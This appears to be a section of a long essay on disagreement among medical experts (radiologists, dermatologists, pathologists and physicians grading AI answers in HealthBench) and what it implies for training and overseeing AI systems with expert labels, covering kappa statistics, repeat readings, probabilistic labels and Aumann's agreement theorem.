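| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cancer: share detected | 100% | 96.7% | 95.0% |
| Any cancer: share of men without it correctly cleared | 26.2% | 40.5% | 54.8% |
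| Significant cancer: share detected | 100% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Significant cancer: share of men without it correctly cleared | 19.6% | 30.4% | 46.4% |

For any cancer, the first and third radiologists balanced misses against false alarms differently, so which of them is better depends on how each error is weighted, as it did with the algorithm and the pathologist who read prostate biopsies. In a set of 100 men with cancer and 100 without, the first radiologist misses nobody and raises about 74 false alarms, while the third misses five men and raises about 45. The doctor who would operate on a 20% risk would prefer the first radiologist (74 points of error against 90), and the doctor who would wait would prefer the third (171 against 221).

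Both radiologists found every significant cancer, but the third radiologist raised fewer false alarms than the other, so the third did better on any reasonable weighting. So the same two people can differ in values on one question and in skill on another. Averaging all three radiologists' scores also did no better than using the third radiologist's scores alone. The area under the ROC curve (the chance that a man with cancer gets a higher score than a man without it) was 0.738 for the average and 0.749 for the third radiologist.

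Sometimes one reader tends to score the same images higher than another does. *Predicting prostate cancer in men with PSA levels of 4–10 ng/mL* compares a radiologist with five years' experience and one with more than 20. The two gave the same score to 131 of 171 men, and the less experienced one gave the higher score in 27 of the other 40. Random errors would have split those 40 more evenly.

Whole hospitals can differ in the same way. *Targeted biopsy with or without systematic biopsy in PI-RADS-stratified prostate biopsy* cites a study in which some centres were twice as likely as others to give a score of 4 or 5. The risk of significant cancer for a score of 4 was 23% at one centre and 68% at another, and for a score of 5 it ranged from 49% to 87%. Differences between patients may explain some of this variation, but a reward model trained on scores from many centres would treat every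 4 as the same answer.

Readers can disagree even on a measurement. In *An online national quality assessment survey of prostate MRI reading*, 43 radiologists assessed up to ten cases each, with an expert consensus as the reference standard. For one prostate, their volume estimates ran from 40 to 107 mL, and the experts put it at 52 mL. Doctors divide the level of a blood marker, PSA, by this volume to get the PSA density, which helps them decide who needs a biopsy. A man with a PSA of 8 ng/mL would have a density of 0.20 by the smallest estimate and 0.07 by the largest.

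AI systems already outperform radiologists on part of this work. The review of targeted biopsy cites an international study in which an AI system reached an area under the curve of 0.91 for significant cancer, against 0.86 for radiologists, and raised half as many false alarms at the same sensitivity of 89.4%. It also cites evidence that AI found a smaller share of individual lesions (80%, against 93% for radiologists). Researchers can make such comparisons because biopsy results don't depend on the radiologists' opinions. Breast density categories have no equivalent test, so if a system disagreed with most radiologists about density, it would be hard to prove the system right.

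### Diagnosing skin from photographs

Dermatologists face many more possible answers. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), from a Google project, compares dermatologists who could choose among 421 conditions. Two dermatologists, one from each of two panels, gave the same main diagnosis 58% of the time. When the researchers combined the answers within each panel of three, the panels agreed 71% of the time. Merging the conditions into 27 groups raised these figures only to 62% and 73%.

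Pooling three opinions therefore removes some, but not most, of the disagreement. A system that copied the first panel perfectly would still be marked wrong on 29% of cases if the developer tested it against the second, and neither panel has a better claim to be the reference standard.

A biopsy is a more independent check, although pathologists disagree about biopsies too. In *Concordance and Accuracy of Teledermatology Using Mobile Phones in the Outpatient Clinic*, three dermatologists diagnosed 60 patients from phone photographs. Their diagnoses matched the biopsy for 60%, 63% and 80% of patients, and the kappas for agreement between them were only 0.53 to 0.58. The gap between 60% and 80% suggests a difference in skill. Without the biopsy results, the study would have shown only that the dermatologists disagreed.

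Doctors can disagree about whether to take a biopsy. *Reliability and Accuracy of Inpatient Teledermatology in Asian Patients* compares dermatologists who saw hospital patients in person with a colleague who assessed them remotely. They agreed on whether to biopsy in 81.1% of cases (kappa 0.55). The remote dermatologist recommended a biopsy for 31.0% of patients, and the in-person dermatologists did so for 21.1%. If both rates cover the same patients, cases where only the remote dermatologist recommended a biopsy were about three times as common as cases where only the in-person dermatologist did.

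Missing information probably explains part of this, since a doctor who can't touch the skin has more reason to ask for a test. Among the 41 patients who had a biopsy, the in-person diagnosis was right for 30 and the remote one for 24. But the remote dermatologist also discharged fewer patients without follow-up (4.7% against 15.8%). That could reflect either greater uncertainty or a more cautious threshold, and we can't tell which from this study.

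Dermatologists sometimes disagree even about whether a photograph is good enough to use. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) starts with 716 cases in which three dermatologists reviewed patients' photographs of their own skin. All three considered the images gradable in only 318 cases. The researchers could reconstruct each dermatologist's list of diagnoses for 78 of those, which were harder than the rest, with more diagnoses per case and lower confidence. They compared each dermatologist with the other two, and compared the AI models with individual dermatologists in the same way. This is fairer than scoring a model against a panel of three and a dermatologist against a panel that includes their own vote.

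### Turning ranked lists into probabilities

All these comparisons reduce a doctor's view to one answer. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*, developed a way to keep more of it. They used the data from the Google project, which cover 16,225 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. At least three dermatologists looked at up to three photographs of each case and gave a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions in order of likelihood, with ties allowed. One case had six lists:

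| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical mole | – |
| 3 | Haemangioma | Ordinary mole, melanoma and bruising (tied) | – |
| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma and skin tag (tied) | – | – |
| 5 | Melanoma | – | – |
| 6 | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Ordinary mole |

The usual method gives a condition 1 point when a dermatologist ranks it first, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, and splits the points between tied conditions. Haemangioma, a growth of blood vessels, gets 1/2 + 1 + 1/3 + 1 = 2.83 points, and melanoma gets 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.33. These are 33% and 27% of the total of 8.67 points. The method then labels the case "haemangioma" and discards the other 67%, even though five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma and only four listed haemangioma.

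Stutz and colleagues replace the label with a probability distribution over conditions. They call these probabilities "plausibilities", written λ, and treat them as unknown because another six dermatologists would have produced somewhat different lists. They try two statistical models.

The simpler one uses a Dirichlet distribution to draw many alternative sets of percentages scattered around those above. A reliability setting, γ, controls the scatter and works roughly like the number of dermatologists. As γ grows, the draws converge on the original percentages, so the usual method amounts to treating the doctors as completely reliable.

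The other is the Plackett–Luce model, which describes how a doctor might produce a list. The doctor picks a first condition with a probability equal to its plausibility, removes it, and picks the next from what remains:

P(haemangioma first, melanoma second) = λ_H × λ_M / (1 − λ_H)

If haemangioma has a plausibility of 0.5 and melanoma 0.3, this is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.3. For tied conditions, the model adds up the probabilities of every order that fits the tie. Bayes' rule then runs the calculation backwards, from the lists to the plausibilities that could have produced them:

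P(λ given the lists) ∝ P(λ) × P(list 1 given λ) × P(list 2 given λ) × …

Here P(λ) is the distribution assumed before seeing any lists. A computer draws 1,000 sets of plausibilities from the result, and each draw has its own most plausible condition. The share of draws that agree on the same condition measures how certain the label is. The accuracy of a classifier becomes

the average, over all cases, of the share of draws whose top condition is among the classifier's top three

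In the example, one classifier suggested an atypical mole, haemangioma and an ordinary mole. The usual method counts this as correct because the list includes haemangioma, even though it omits melanoma, which most of the dermatologists had considered. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the classifier is right in 70% of draws, and under the simpler model in 52%. Another classifier, which suggested haemangioma, an ordinary mole and melanoma, was right in 100% and 99% of draws respectively. Training on the single label would reward both classifiers equally, while training on the draws would favour the second. The dermatologists would need to list the other diagnoses they had considered, but they wouldn't have to agree first.

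### How far the accuracy moves

Stutz and colleagues tested four classifiers on the 1,939 test cases. In at least a quarter of the cases, the top condition often changed between draws. A classifier's top-three accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points, or about 78 cases, between the most and least favourable draws. Scoring against the usual single labels typically overestimated performance, in some tests by several points.

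The figures dropped much further when a classifier had to name exactly the two or three most plausible conditions, in any order. The ranking of the classifiers also changed, so a developer could pick a different one depending on the measure. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk was of limited help, because many cases had evidence for more than one risk level, which makes a figure such as "accuracy on high-risk cases" hard to define.

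The four-point figure may understate the effect of schools of thought. The models draw plausibilities for each case separately, so draws that hurt the classifier on some cases tend to be offset by draws that help it on others. If a stricter group of dermatologists would put melanoma first in most of the doubtful cases, replacing the panel with members of that group would move many labels in the same direction, and the accuracy could change by far more than four points.

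The models also assume that doctors' lists are independent once the plausibilities are fixed. The result is therefore much the same whether the doctors are split into two firm schools or are all unsure, as with a reward model's scores, although the original lists would show the difference. Stutz and colleagues also set aside uncertainty about how to define the conditions, which is one of the main sources of principled disagreement.

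They do model the doctors' errors and the limits of a photograph. In an informal review, two dermatologists looked at some of the most uncertain cases and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive pictures, and little to mistakes. For at least 250 of the test cases, trusting the doctors more didn't make the label more certain. More careful labelling probably wouldn't help in those cases, though a physical examination or a biopsy might.

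Single labels can also mislead developers who use prediction sets, which are lists of conditions meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz et al., 2023) reports that skin-condition sets designed from voted labels to contain the right condition 72% of the time fell short by 10% on average when compared with the experts' actual annotations.

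*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that single labels also favour overconfident systems. Suppose six of ten doctors call a growth malignant, and one system gives a 60% probability of cancer while another gives 100%. The developer scores each system by the squared gap between its probability and the label, so lower is better. Against the majority label, the cautious system scores 0.16 and the confident one scores 0. Against the ten individual opinions, the cautious system has the better average score, 0.24 compared with 0.40.

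According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), even an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random when the reference answers are uncertain enough. On a yes-or-no question that splits the profession evenly, the expert and the random labeler would each match the label about half the time. An AI system that matches the experts' scores on such questions may therefore still be less skilled than they are.

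### Why the kappas don't form a league table

The studies differ in what the readers judged and in what the researchers compared their answers with. This makes it hard to rank specialties by their kappas, for instance to find the fields where human judges are reliable enough for debate.

| What the readers judged | Readers | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a spot is a lung nodule | Four per scan | None, only the other readers |
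| Whether a breast is dense | 83 | None, only later assessments of the same woman |
| PI-RADS score (2026 study) | Three | Whether the man had cancer |
| Prostate volume | 43 | Expert consensus |
| Skin condition, from phone photographs | Three | Biopsy |
| Whether to biopsy the skin | A remote and an in-person dermatologist | None, only the other reader |
| Ranked list of skin conditions | At least three per case | A distribution inferred from the same readers' lists |

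Kappa depends heavily on the number of possible answers. One dermatologist in the phone study matched the biopsy for 60% of patients, with a kappa of 0.58, while the dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy agreed in 81.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.55. Two readers choosing among dozens of diagnoses would almost never agree by chance, so kappa stays much closer to the raw percentage than it does for a yes-or-no question.

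Moving a cut-off can change kappa even when the readers and the scans stay the same. The ProScreen study gives Fleiss' kappas for three judgments of the same prostates. If p is the average share of "yes" answers, the agreement expected by chance is p² + (1 − p)². Rearranging the formula for kappa then gives the raw agreement.

| Judgment | Average share of "yes" | Kappa | Chance agreement | Raw agreement |
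|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion scoring 3 or more | 75% | 0.40 | 63% | 78% |
| Lesion scoring 4 or 5 | 61% | 0.60 | 52% | 81% |
| Cancer of advanced stage (T3–4) | 26% | 0.49 | 62% | 80% |

Raw agreement rises by only 3 points from the first row to the second, but kappa rises by half. Part of the rise in kappa comes from the higher raw agreement, and the rest from the lower agreement expected by chance.

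Weighting kappa by the size of each disagreement also changes the figure. The breast density radiologist who chose a different category on 37% of repeat readings still had a weighted kappa of at least 0.82, which is "very good" on common scales, because every change was to a neighbouring category. This kappa measures one reader's consistency, and people usually agree with themselves more than with others.

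## Telling noise and error from settled differences

Two groups of experts can have the same kappa for different reasons. In one group, each member may consistently apply a different standard, while in the other, everyone may waver over the same cases. A developer can deal with wavering by collecting more verdicts, but more verdicts won't show which standard is right. To tell these situations apart, researchers need to have the same experts judge the cases again or find evidence from outside the group, such as, in medicine, what later happened to the patients.

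### Reading the same slides twice

At least nine months after the first round of the breast biopsy study, 49 of its pathologists read their 60 slides again. Elmore and colleagues also had 118 of the pathologists in the skin biopsy study reread their slides after at least eight months. They reordered the slides and didn't tell the pathologists that the slides were repeats.

| Diagnosis | Same pathologist agreed months later | A different pathologist agreed |
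|---|---|---|
| Breast: benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |
| Breast: atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Breast: DCIS | 84% | 79% |
| Breast: invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Skin: class I (such as common moles) | 77% | 71% |
| Skin: class II | 35% | 25% |
| Skin: class III | 60% | 45% |
| Skin: class IV | 63% | 46% |
| Skin: class V (thicker melanomas) | 83% | 77% |

A pathologist who diagnosed atypia had about an even chance of repeating that diagnosis the next time. For class II skin growths, the chance was about one in three. Across all the skin slides, pathologists agreed with themselves 67% of the time and with each other 55%.

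In 196 of 5,112 pairs of readings (4%), the same pathologist put a growth in one of the two mildest classes in one reading and called it an invasive melanoma in the other.

When the skin pathologists changed their minds, they moved to a more serious class 930 times and to a milder one 764 times, a fairly even split. But in 87% of their first-round disagreements with the expert panel, they chose a milder class than the panel did. Although the test set contained more serious growths than mild ones, which left more room to err on the mild side, wavering alone is unlikely to produce so large an imbalance.

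### An upper limit on principled disagreement

Repeat readings limit how much disagreement can come from settled differences. Let D_pair be the chance that two pathologists give different answers for the same slide, and D_self the chance that one pathologist gives different answers on two occasions. If all pathologists had the same tendencies and merely wavered, the two numbers would be equal. Any excess in D_pair comes from stable differences between people:

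stable share = (D_pair − D_self) / D_pair

Stable differences account for (45 − 33) / 45, or about 27%, of the disagreement on the skin slides. For breast atypia the share is (57 − 47) / 57, or about 18%, although the confidence intervals for the two rates allow anything from 4% to 31%. The share due to differences in principle must be smaller, because stable differences also include differences in skill.

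The calculation assumes that no pathologist changed standards between the two readings. If some had adopted new criteria, it would count their changed answers as wavering, and the true share could be higher.

The limit also applies only to single readings. Suppose one pathologist calls a slide atypia 60% of the time and another does so 40% of the time. On single readings they disagree 52% of the time, and each disagrees with their own earlier answer 48% of the time, so the stable share is 8%. But if both read the slide many times and reported their usual answer, they would disagree every time. Removing the noise would reveal a difference in standards that it had mostly hidden. A developer therefore can't assume that 27% is the most disagreement that would remain among skin pathologists who had time to reflect.

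### What the disagreements were about

Before the breast study began, its three panel members read 336 cases alone and then met to discuss the ones they had disagreed on. Allison, Reisch and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding diagnostic variability in breast pathology*, analysed transcripts of 16 hours of these meetings, which covered 201 cases.

Some disagreements came from poor slides or too little tissue, and others from how the study recorded diagnoses. Panel members had described what they saw in words, and some descriptions had ended up in the wrong category, so the researchers designed a standard electronic form. Both problems can be fixed. But the disagreements that came from the pathologists themselves were mostly about whether the tissue met the criteria for a diagnosis, most often atypia.

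That last cause is harder to classify. Two people can accept the same written criterion and still differ on how abnormal a cell has to look to satisfy it. The panel agreed on a diagnosis for every case after discussion, but the study needed one reference diagnosis per case, so a member might have agreed without being persuaded.

Experts sometimes know that a case is doubtful. *A Framework for Evaluating Diagnostic Discordance in Pathology* (2014) compares the original diagnoses of 395 breast cases with an expert's, after removing cases with data errors. The two diagnoses had clinically important differences in 38 cases (9.6%). In 20 of these, the original pathologist or the expert had considered the case borderline. A developer could have found about half of the important disagreements by asking the judges to mark borderline cases. In the other 18 cases, neither person seems to have noticed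 that a colleague might see the slide differently.

### Cautious or less skilled?

A doctor may diagnose a disease more often than colleagues do because of different values, such as a greater fear of missing a case, or because of a difference in skill. Suppose two radiologists share the first doctor's weights from the biopsy example, 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss, so that both should diagnose pneumonia whenever the risk is above 10%. Suppose also that 15% of the patients sent for a chest X-ray have pneumonia. A radiologist who read the X-rays perfectly would diagnose exactly those 15%. One who couldn't read them at all would have to treat every patient as a 15% risk, and so would diagnose everyone.

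Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists who diagnose pneumonia. Their model suggests that radiologists consider a miss worse than a false alarm, and that the less skilled ones respond by diagnosing on weaker evidence. Skill can explain 39% of the variation in how often radiologists diagnose pneumonia. The study covers more than four million potential cases, and skill accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases, according to a summary from SIEPR, the Stanford research institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows.

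The study compares how often each radiologist diagnoses pneumonia with how many cases that radiologist misses. If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases but make more false diagnoses. If someone diagnoses it more often and misses just as many cases, caution can't be the whole explanation.

Chan and colleagues also conclude that policies to improve skill would work better than uniform guidelines on when to diagnose. A less skilled radiologist who copied an expert's diagnosis rate would still pick many of the wrong patients and would miss more cases than before. So in oversight, a developer shouldn't assume that every lenient or strict judge belongs to a legitimate school of thought. Much of the 61% of variation that skill doesn't explain could reflect real differences in how radiologists weigh errors, but separating these from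 differences in skill requires data on missed cases, which many fields lack.

### When follow-up can settle who was right

Elmore and colleagues write that their skin study grew out of Joann Elmore's own biopsy, which received three interpretations ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. Waiting to see which interpretation was right works for only some medical questions.

*How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) used data on the screening mammograms of 155 women. Of these women, 27 were diagnosed with cancer within 12 months, and the other 128 remained free of cancer for two years. The researchers could therefore mark each radiologist's decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests as right or wrong. This standard doesn't depend on another radiologist's opinion of the same image, though it would count a slow cancer found in the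 third year as no cancer.

Treatment makes it much harder to find out which expert was right. Suppose one pathologist thinks a growth is an early melanoma and another thinks it is a harmless mole. A surgeon removes it, and ten years later the patient is well. This outcome fits both diagnoses, because the operation could have stopped a cancer from spreading or could have been unnecessary. If the surgeon had left the growth alone and it had spread, the first pathologist would have been right, but a doctor who takes that diagnosis seriously won't wait to see. Even if the growth had stayed harmless for ten years, that wouldn't have proved the second pathologist right, because it might still have spread later.

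Another difficulty is overdiagnosis, which means finding a disease that meets the criteria for cancer but would never have harmed the patient. A pathologist can correctly identify cancer on a slide even though the patient would have been better off without the diagnosis. Two evidence reviews, *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* and *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, consider whether doctors should stop calling some of the mildest conditions cancer. Supporters and opponents of this change could agree on what the microscope shows.

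A study could follow patients with low-risk DCIS who choose monitoring over surgery and count how many develop a dangerous cancer. But whether a case counts as low-risk depends partly on its grade, and pathologists often disagree about grade. The DCIS review cites a survey of 12 studies, covering 1,301 lesions, in which every study found substantial disagreement. Different pathologists would therefore enrol different patients, and the result would depend on who did the grading.

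A study of 85 readers in the prostate review shows the same lopsided pattern as the skin biopsies. The readers graded cancers lower than an expert consensus in 22.5% of 1,700 readings and higher in only 7.0%. The study calls these readings undergrading and overgrading, which assumes that the experts were right. If the patients whose cancers the readers graded lower did just as well without treatment, one might conclude that the experts were overgrading.

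If doctors monitor many patients without treating them, researchers can still check whose diagnoses better predict which growths become dangerous. That would be good evidence of skill, but it wouldn't settle the diagnoses of growths that surgeons had already removed. It also wouldn't settle the two doctors' dispute about whether to operate, since they already agree on the risk.

### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

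When outcomes are missing, a developer might look for good judges by checking who agrees most with the others. Kurvers and colleagues show when this works. Suppose an expert is right with probability pᵢ and a colleague is right with probability p on the same yes-or-no questions, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

expected agreement = pᵢ × p + (1 − pᵢ) × (1 − p)

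If the colleague is right 80% of the time, an expert who is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 74% of cases, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 56%. If the colleague is right only 40% of the time, the better expert will agree with them less often than the worse one, on 42% of cases compared with 48%. So the method works if the rest of the group is right more often than wrong on average.

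Kurvers and colleagues tested this on four sets of data.

| Task | People | Cases | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling women after a mammogram | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Recognising melanoma in skin images | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting political and economic events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Saying which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

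People who performed well tended to give the same answers, while those who performed badly made different mistakes from one another. About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to identify good performers. Groups of three whose members agreed more with each other also made better majority decisions, because their members were individually more accurate.

A panel of pathologists determined which skin images showed melanoma, so the skin result shows only that dermatologists who agree with other dermatologists also tend to agree with that panel. The correct answers for the forecasts and city sizes didn't depend on expert judgment, and the correlations there were equally strong, so the general finding doesn't depend on experts checking each other.

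But the method failed on cases where most people were wrong, which Kurvers and colleagues call "wicked" cases. They also warn that it can fail if some groups of judges share errors that others don't. They saw no sign of this in their data, but it could happen with two schools of pathologists. Suppose ten pathologists read 100 slides and all get the same 80 right. On the other 20, seven follow a standard by which they call the growths benign, and three follow one by which they call them cancer. A member of the larger school agrees with the other nine on 93% of slides on average, and a member of the smaller school on 84%. If the 20 growths later prove dangerous, the smaller school was right on every slide and the larger one on only 80%. Choosing judges by agreement would then have selected the less accurate ones, even though average accuracy was 86%, well above one half.

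Asking the judges how sure they are doesn't solve this problem. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) paired people who had done a perceptual task separately and took the more confident person's answer. This usually beat the better of the two individuals, but it did worse when most participants were wrong. Koriat's explanation is that confidence tracks how widely other people share an answer rather than whether it is correct. Among the skin pathologists, 86% said they were at least moderately confident in their assessments of these growths, although 96% found them challenging.

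Irving and colleagues suggested weighting judges in debate by their agreement with the majority. This is a reasonable way to find careless judges on ordinary questions, but not on questions where a field has divided into schools.

### Physicians grading AI answers

The medical studies so far concern slides and images, but developers also ask experts to judge an AI system's written answers. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, includes physicians' judgments of whether an AI system's reply in a conversation about health meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

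Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated how much of the variation in the grades depended on who did the grading and which criterion they used.

| Source | Share of the variance in grades |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Unexplained | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means that few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest overall. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians could still belong to different schools of thought, though. One who is strict about emergencies and relaxed about tone would have an average pass rate, so the 2.4% would not reflect either habit. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the criterion's share of the variance fell by half when they allowed for each physician interpreting each criterion differently. If the lost half reflects personal readings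 of the criteria, those readings account for about 8% of the variance, roughly three times as much as general strictness.

*Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, names these differences. Level noise is a judge's general strictness or leniency, and pattern noise is a judge's own reaction to particular cases. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the unexplained 81.8% as a mixture of pattern noise and occasion noise.

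That overstates the noise, because some replies are better than others and the paper's model has no separate term for the quality of a reply. A rough calculation starts with how often two physicians disagreed when they graded the same case, which was about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no grades, the variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.181. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 61% of the variance and the criteria for another 16%, which leaves about 23% for real differences between cases that the physicians agreed on. Those differences make up more than a quarter of the variance that the criteria don't explain. The physicians still disagreed a great deal, with a kappa of about 0.38.

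It was also hard to predict which cases would split the experts. None of the 300 pairs of medical specialties differed significantly in disagreement. A model that used features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion reached an area under the curve of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, and models that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study that reached 0.78 for disagreement over eye images, so the difficulty may depend on the task. In the debate protocol in which Alice has to predict how a pool of judges will split, a trained debater should be able to do much better than these simple models, but the split may not be obvious from the text.

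### Missing information and recognised ambiguity

A separate group of physicians had agreed on labels marking whether each conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied, or whether the medicine itself was uncertain. These labels provided the strongest clue to the source of the disagreement.

| Type of conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
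| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a split were 2.55 times as high in conversations with missing information as in those with no uncertainty. For medical uncertainty, the ratio was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling gaps in the conversations is the most promising way to reduce disagreement. But they point out that these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would probably remain.

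The apparent effect of missing information on disagreement may come partly from the criteria used for grading. Disagreement ranged from 19% for criteria about hedging to 30% for criteria about asking for more context, and conversations with missing information may have been graded more often on criteria about asking for context. A better test would add the missing details to some conversations and have physicians grade both versions.

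The physicians were judging whether a reply met a criterion, not choosing a treatment, so the 1.01 isn't evidence that principled disagreement is rare. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. The labels also cover only uncertainty that physicians recognised. If two schools each think the answer is obvious, neither will mark the question as uncertain, and their disagreement will appear in another row of the table. The result is encouraging for oversight because experts seem able to judge answers to questions they know to be open, but it provides little evidence about disputes they haven't noticed.

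### Why two graders are not enough

In 94.1% of the HealthBench cases, exactly two physicians gave a grade. When they disagree, the result is a tie, which could mean that the profession is evenly divided or that one of the two made an unusual choice.

The overall disagreement rate of 22.5% doesn't help to decide between these possibilities. Physicians would disagree at about that rate if they split 87 to 13 on every case, because two chosen at random would then disagree 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 = 22.6% of the time. They would also disagree at that rate if they were unanimous on 55% of cases and evenly divided on the other 45%. Occasional slips could explain the first pattern, while the second would mean that nearly half of the cases were deeply contested. A developer would want to respond very differently to the two patterns, but can't tell from pairs of grades which is true.

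More graders would distinguish these two patterns, but they wouldn't show whether the divided physicians had settled views. Suppose that on one case every physician is undecided and says yes half the time, while on another half of the physicians always say yes and the other half always say no. If twenty physicians graded both cases once, each case would get about ten yeses. If the same physicians graded them again, about half would change their answer on the first case, and none would on the second.

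No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise, the inconsistency in one person's judgments of the same case, might make up 20% to 40% of the unexplained variance. They base this on how often breast pathologists changed their diagnosis of atypia when they reread a slide. The pathology studies could also support a much higher figure, since about 73% of the disagreement on skin slides would have arisen even if the same person had read them twice. But examining tissue and grading text are different tasks, and neither estimate is very reliable without repeat grades.

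Repeat grades would be inexpensive to collect. If physicians agreed with themselves about as often as the skin pathologists did, around 340 repeat grades, less than 1% of the grades in the collection, would measure the rate to within five percentage points. A developer would need somewhat more if only a few physicians did the repeats. The developer could also look for groups of physicians who keep siding with each other across many similar cases, which would suggest a school of thought even without repeat grades.

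### Noise to reduce or information to keep

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat variation between judges as a fault that an organisation should measure and reduce. The repeat readings strongly support this view. If a pathologist would have given a different diagnosis a few months later, the patient gains nothing from the variation, and averaging several readings would help.

But their categories also cover differences that the judges would defend. The two doctors who act on risks above 10% and above 30% produce level noise, because one consistently operates more than the other. A hospital could remove this noise by telling both to operate above 15%. Patients would benefit from getting the same treatment whichever doctor they saw, but the doctor with the 30% threshold would say that the hospital now operates too often. Reducing this kind of noise means choosing between the doctors' values,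 and the hospital can't make that choice by measuring noise.

Researchers who study labels for AI training have argued for keeping the variation among them. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty reject the assumption that every item has one true label. They trace disagreement to ambiguous material, vague instructions and differences between labellers. Barbara Plank (2022) similarly treats what she calls human label variation as more than noise. A developer who keeps every label can distinguish an AI system that got a case wrong from one that sided with a minority of physicians.

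The repeat readings also support this view. When pathologists reread slides, they changed their minds most often about atypia and class II skin growths, so even one person's wavering is a sign that a slide is borderline, and a single label would discard that sign. But a minority answer isn't reasonable just because someone gave it. If three out of ten pathologists overlook a small patch of tumour, a system trained to report a 30% chance that the tissue is benign has learned to reproduce their mistake.

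In practice, people who want to reduce noise and people who want to preserve label variation would often recommend the same thing. If ten pathologists split five to five on whether a skin growth is melanoma, both groups would have good reason to order a stain or a genetic test. They would disagree if the results came back and the same five pathologists still called it melanoma. Those who want to reduce noise would then choose one standard for all ten pathologists, while the others would keep both answers in the data.

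## Experiments in which clinicians vote or discuss

When pathologists still disagree after every test result is in, they can try sharing their opinions with each other. A theorem from 1976 suggests that, under certain conditions, this alone should end the disagreement.

### Why honest people might have to agree

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must give an event the same probability if they start from the same prior and their current probabilities for the event are common knowledge. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other. Having the same prior means that they would give every possibility the same probability before seeing any evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

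The proof starts with the set of situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge between two doctors. This set divides into smaller sets according to what the first doctor might have observed, and in each of these the first doctor would give the same probability of cancer, q₁. The probability of cancer over the whole set is therefore q₁. The same reasoning for the second doctor gives q₂. Both are the probability of cancer over the same set under the same prior, so q₁ = q₂.

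Suppose two doctors both start with a 20% probability of cancer, or odds of 1 to 4. One sees a scan that is four times as likely if the patient has cancer, and moves to 50%. The other sees a blood test that is half as likely if the patient has cancer, and moves to 11%. If the two tests are independent given the patient's condition, each doctor can work out the strength of the other's evidence from the probability they state. Both then reach

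odds of cancer = 1/4 × 4 × 1/2 = 1/2, or a probability of 33%

Now suppose both doctors see both results, but the second trained at a hospital where half of such patients had cancer, and so starts with a 50% estimate. The same evidence raises the first doctor's estimate to 33% and the second's to 67%. They can repeat these numbers to each other without learning anything new about the patient. The premise of a common prior fails for doctors from different schools.

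One reply is that training is evidence too, so the doctors could pool the cases that shaped their priors. This would work if they knew what had happened to those patients. But a pathologist often learns from a teacher's diagnoses of growths that surgeons then removed, so the pathologist can't learn from those cases whether the teacher was right.

The theorem also assumes that both people assign a probability to the same event. Two pathologists who define atypia differently are judging different events, even if they use the same word. The theorem covers beliefs, not actions, so its conclusion already holds for the two doctors who agree on a 20% risk but disagree about operating.

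### What to do when an equal disagrees

Philosophers have asked what someone should believe after learning that a peer disagrees, meaning someone with the same evidence who is equally good at judging it. David Christensen (2007) gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. Neither has a good reason to trust their own answer more, so both should become much less confident. Adam Elga (2007) defends a general version of this idea, called the equal weight view. If two equally accurate pathologists give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so before they look again, each should think they have a 50% chance of being right.

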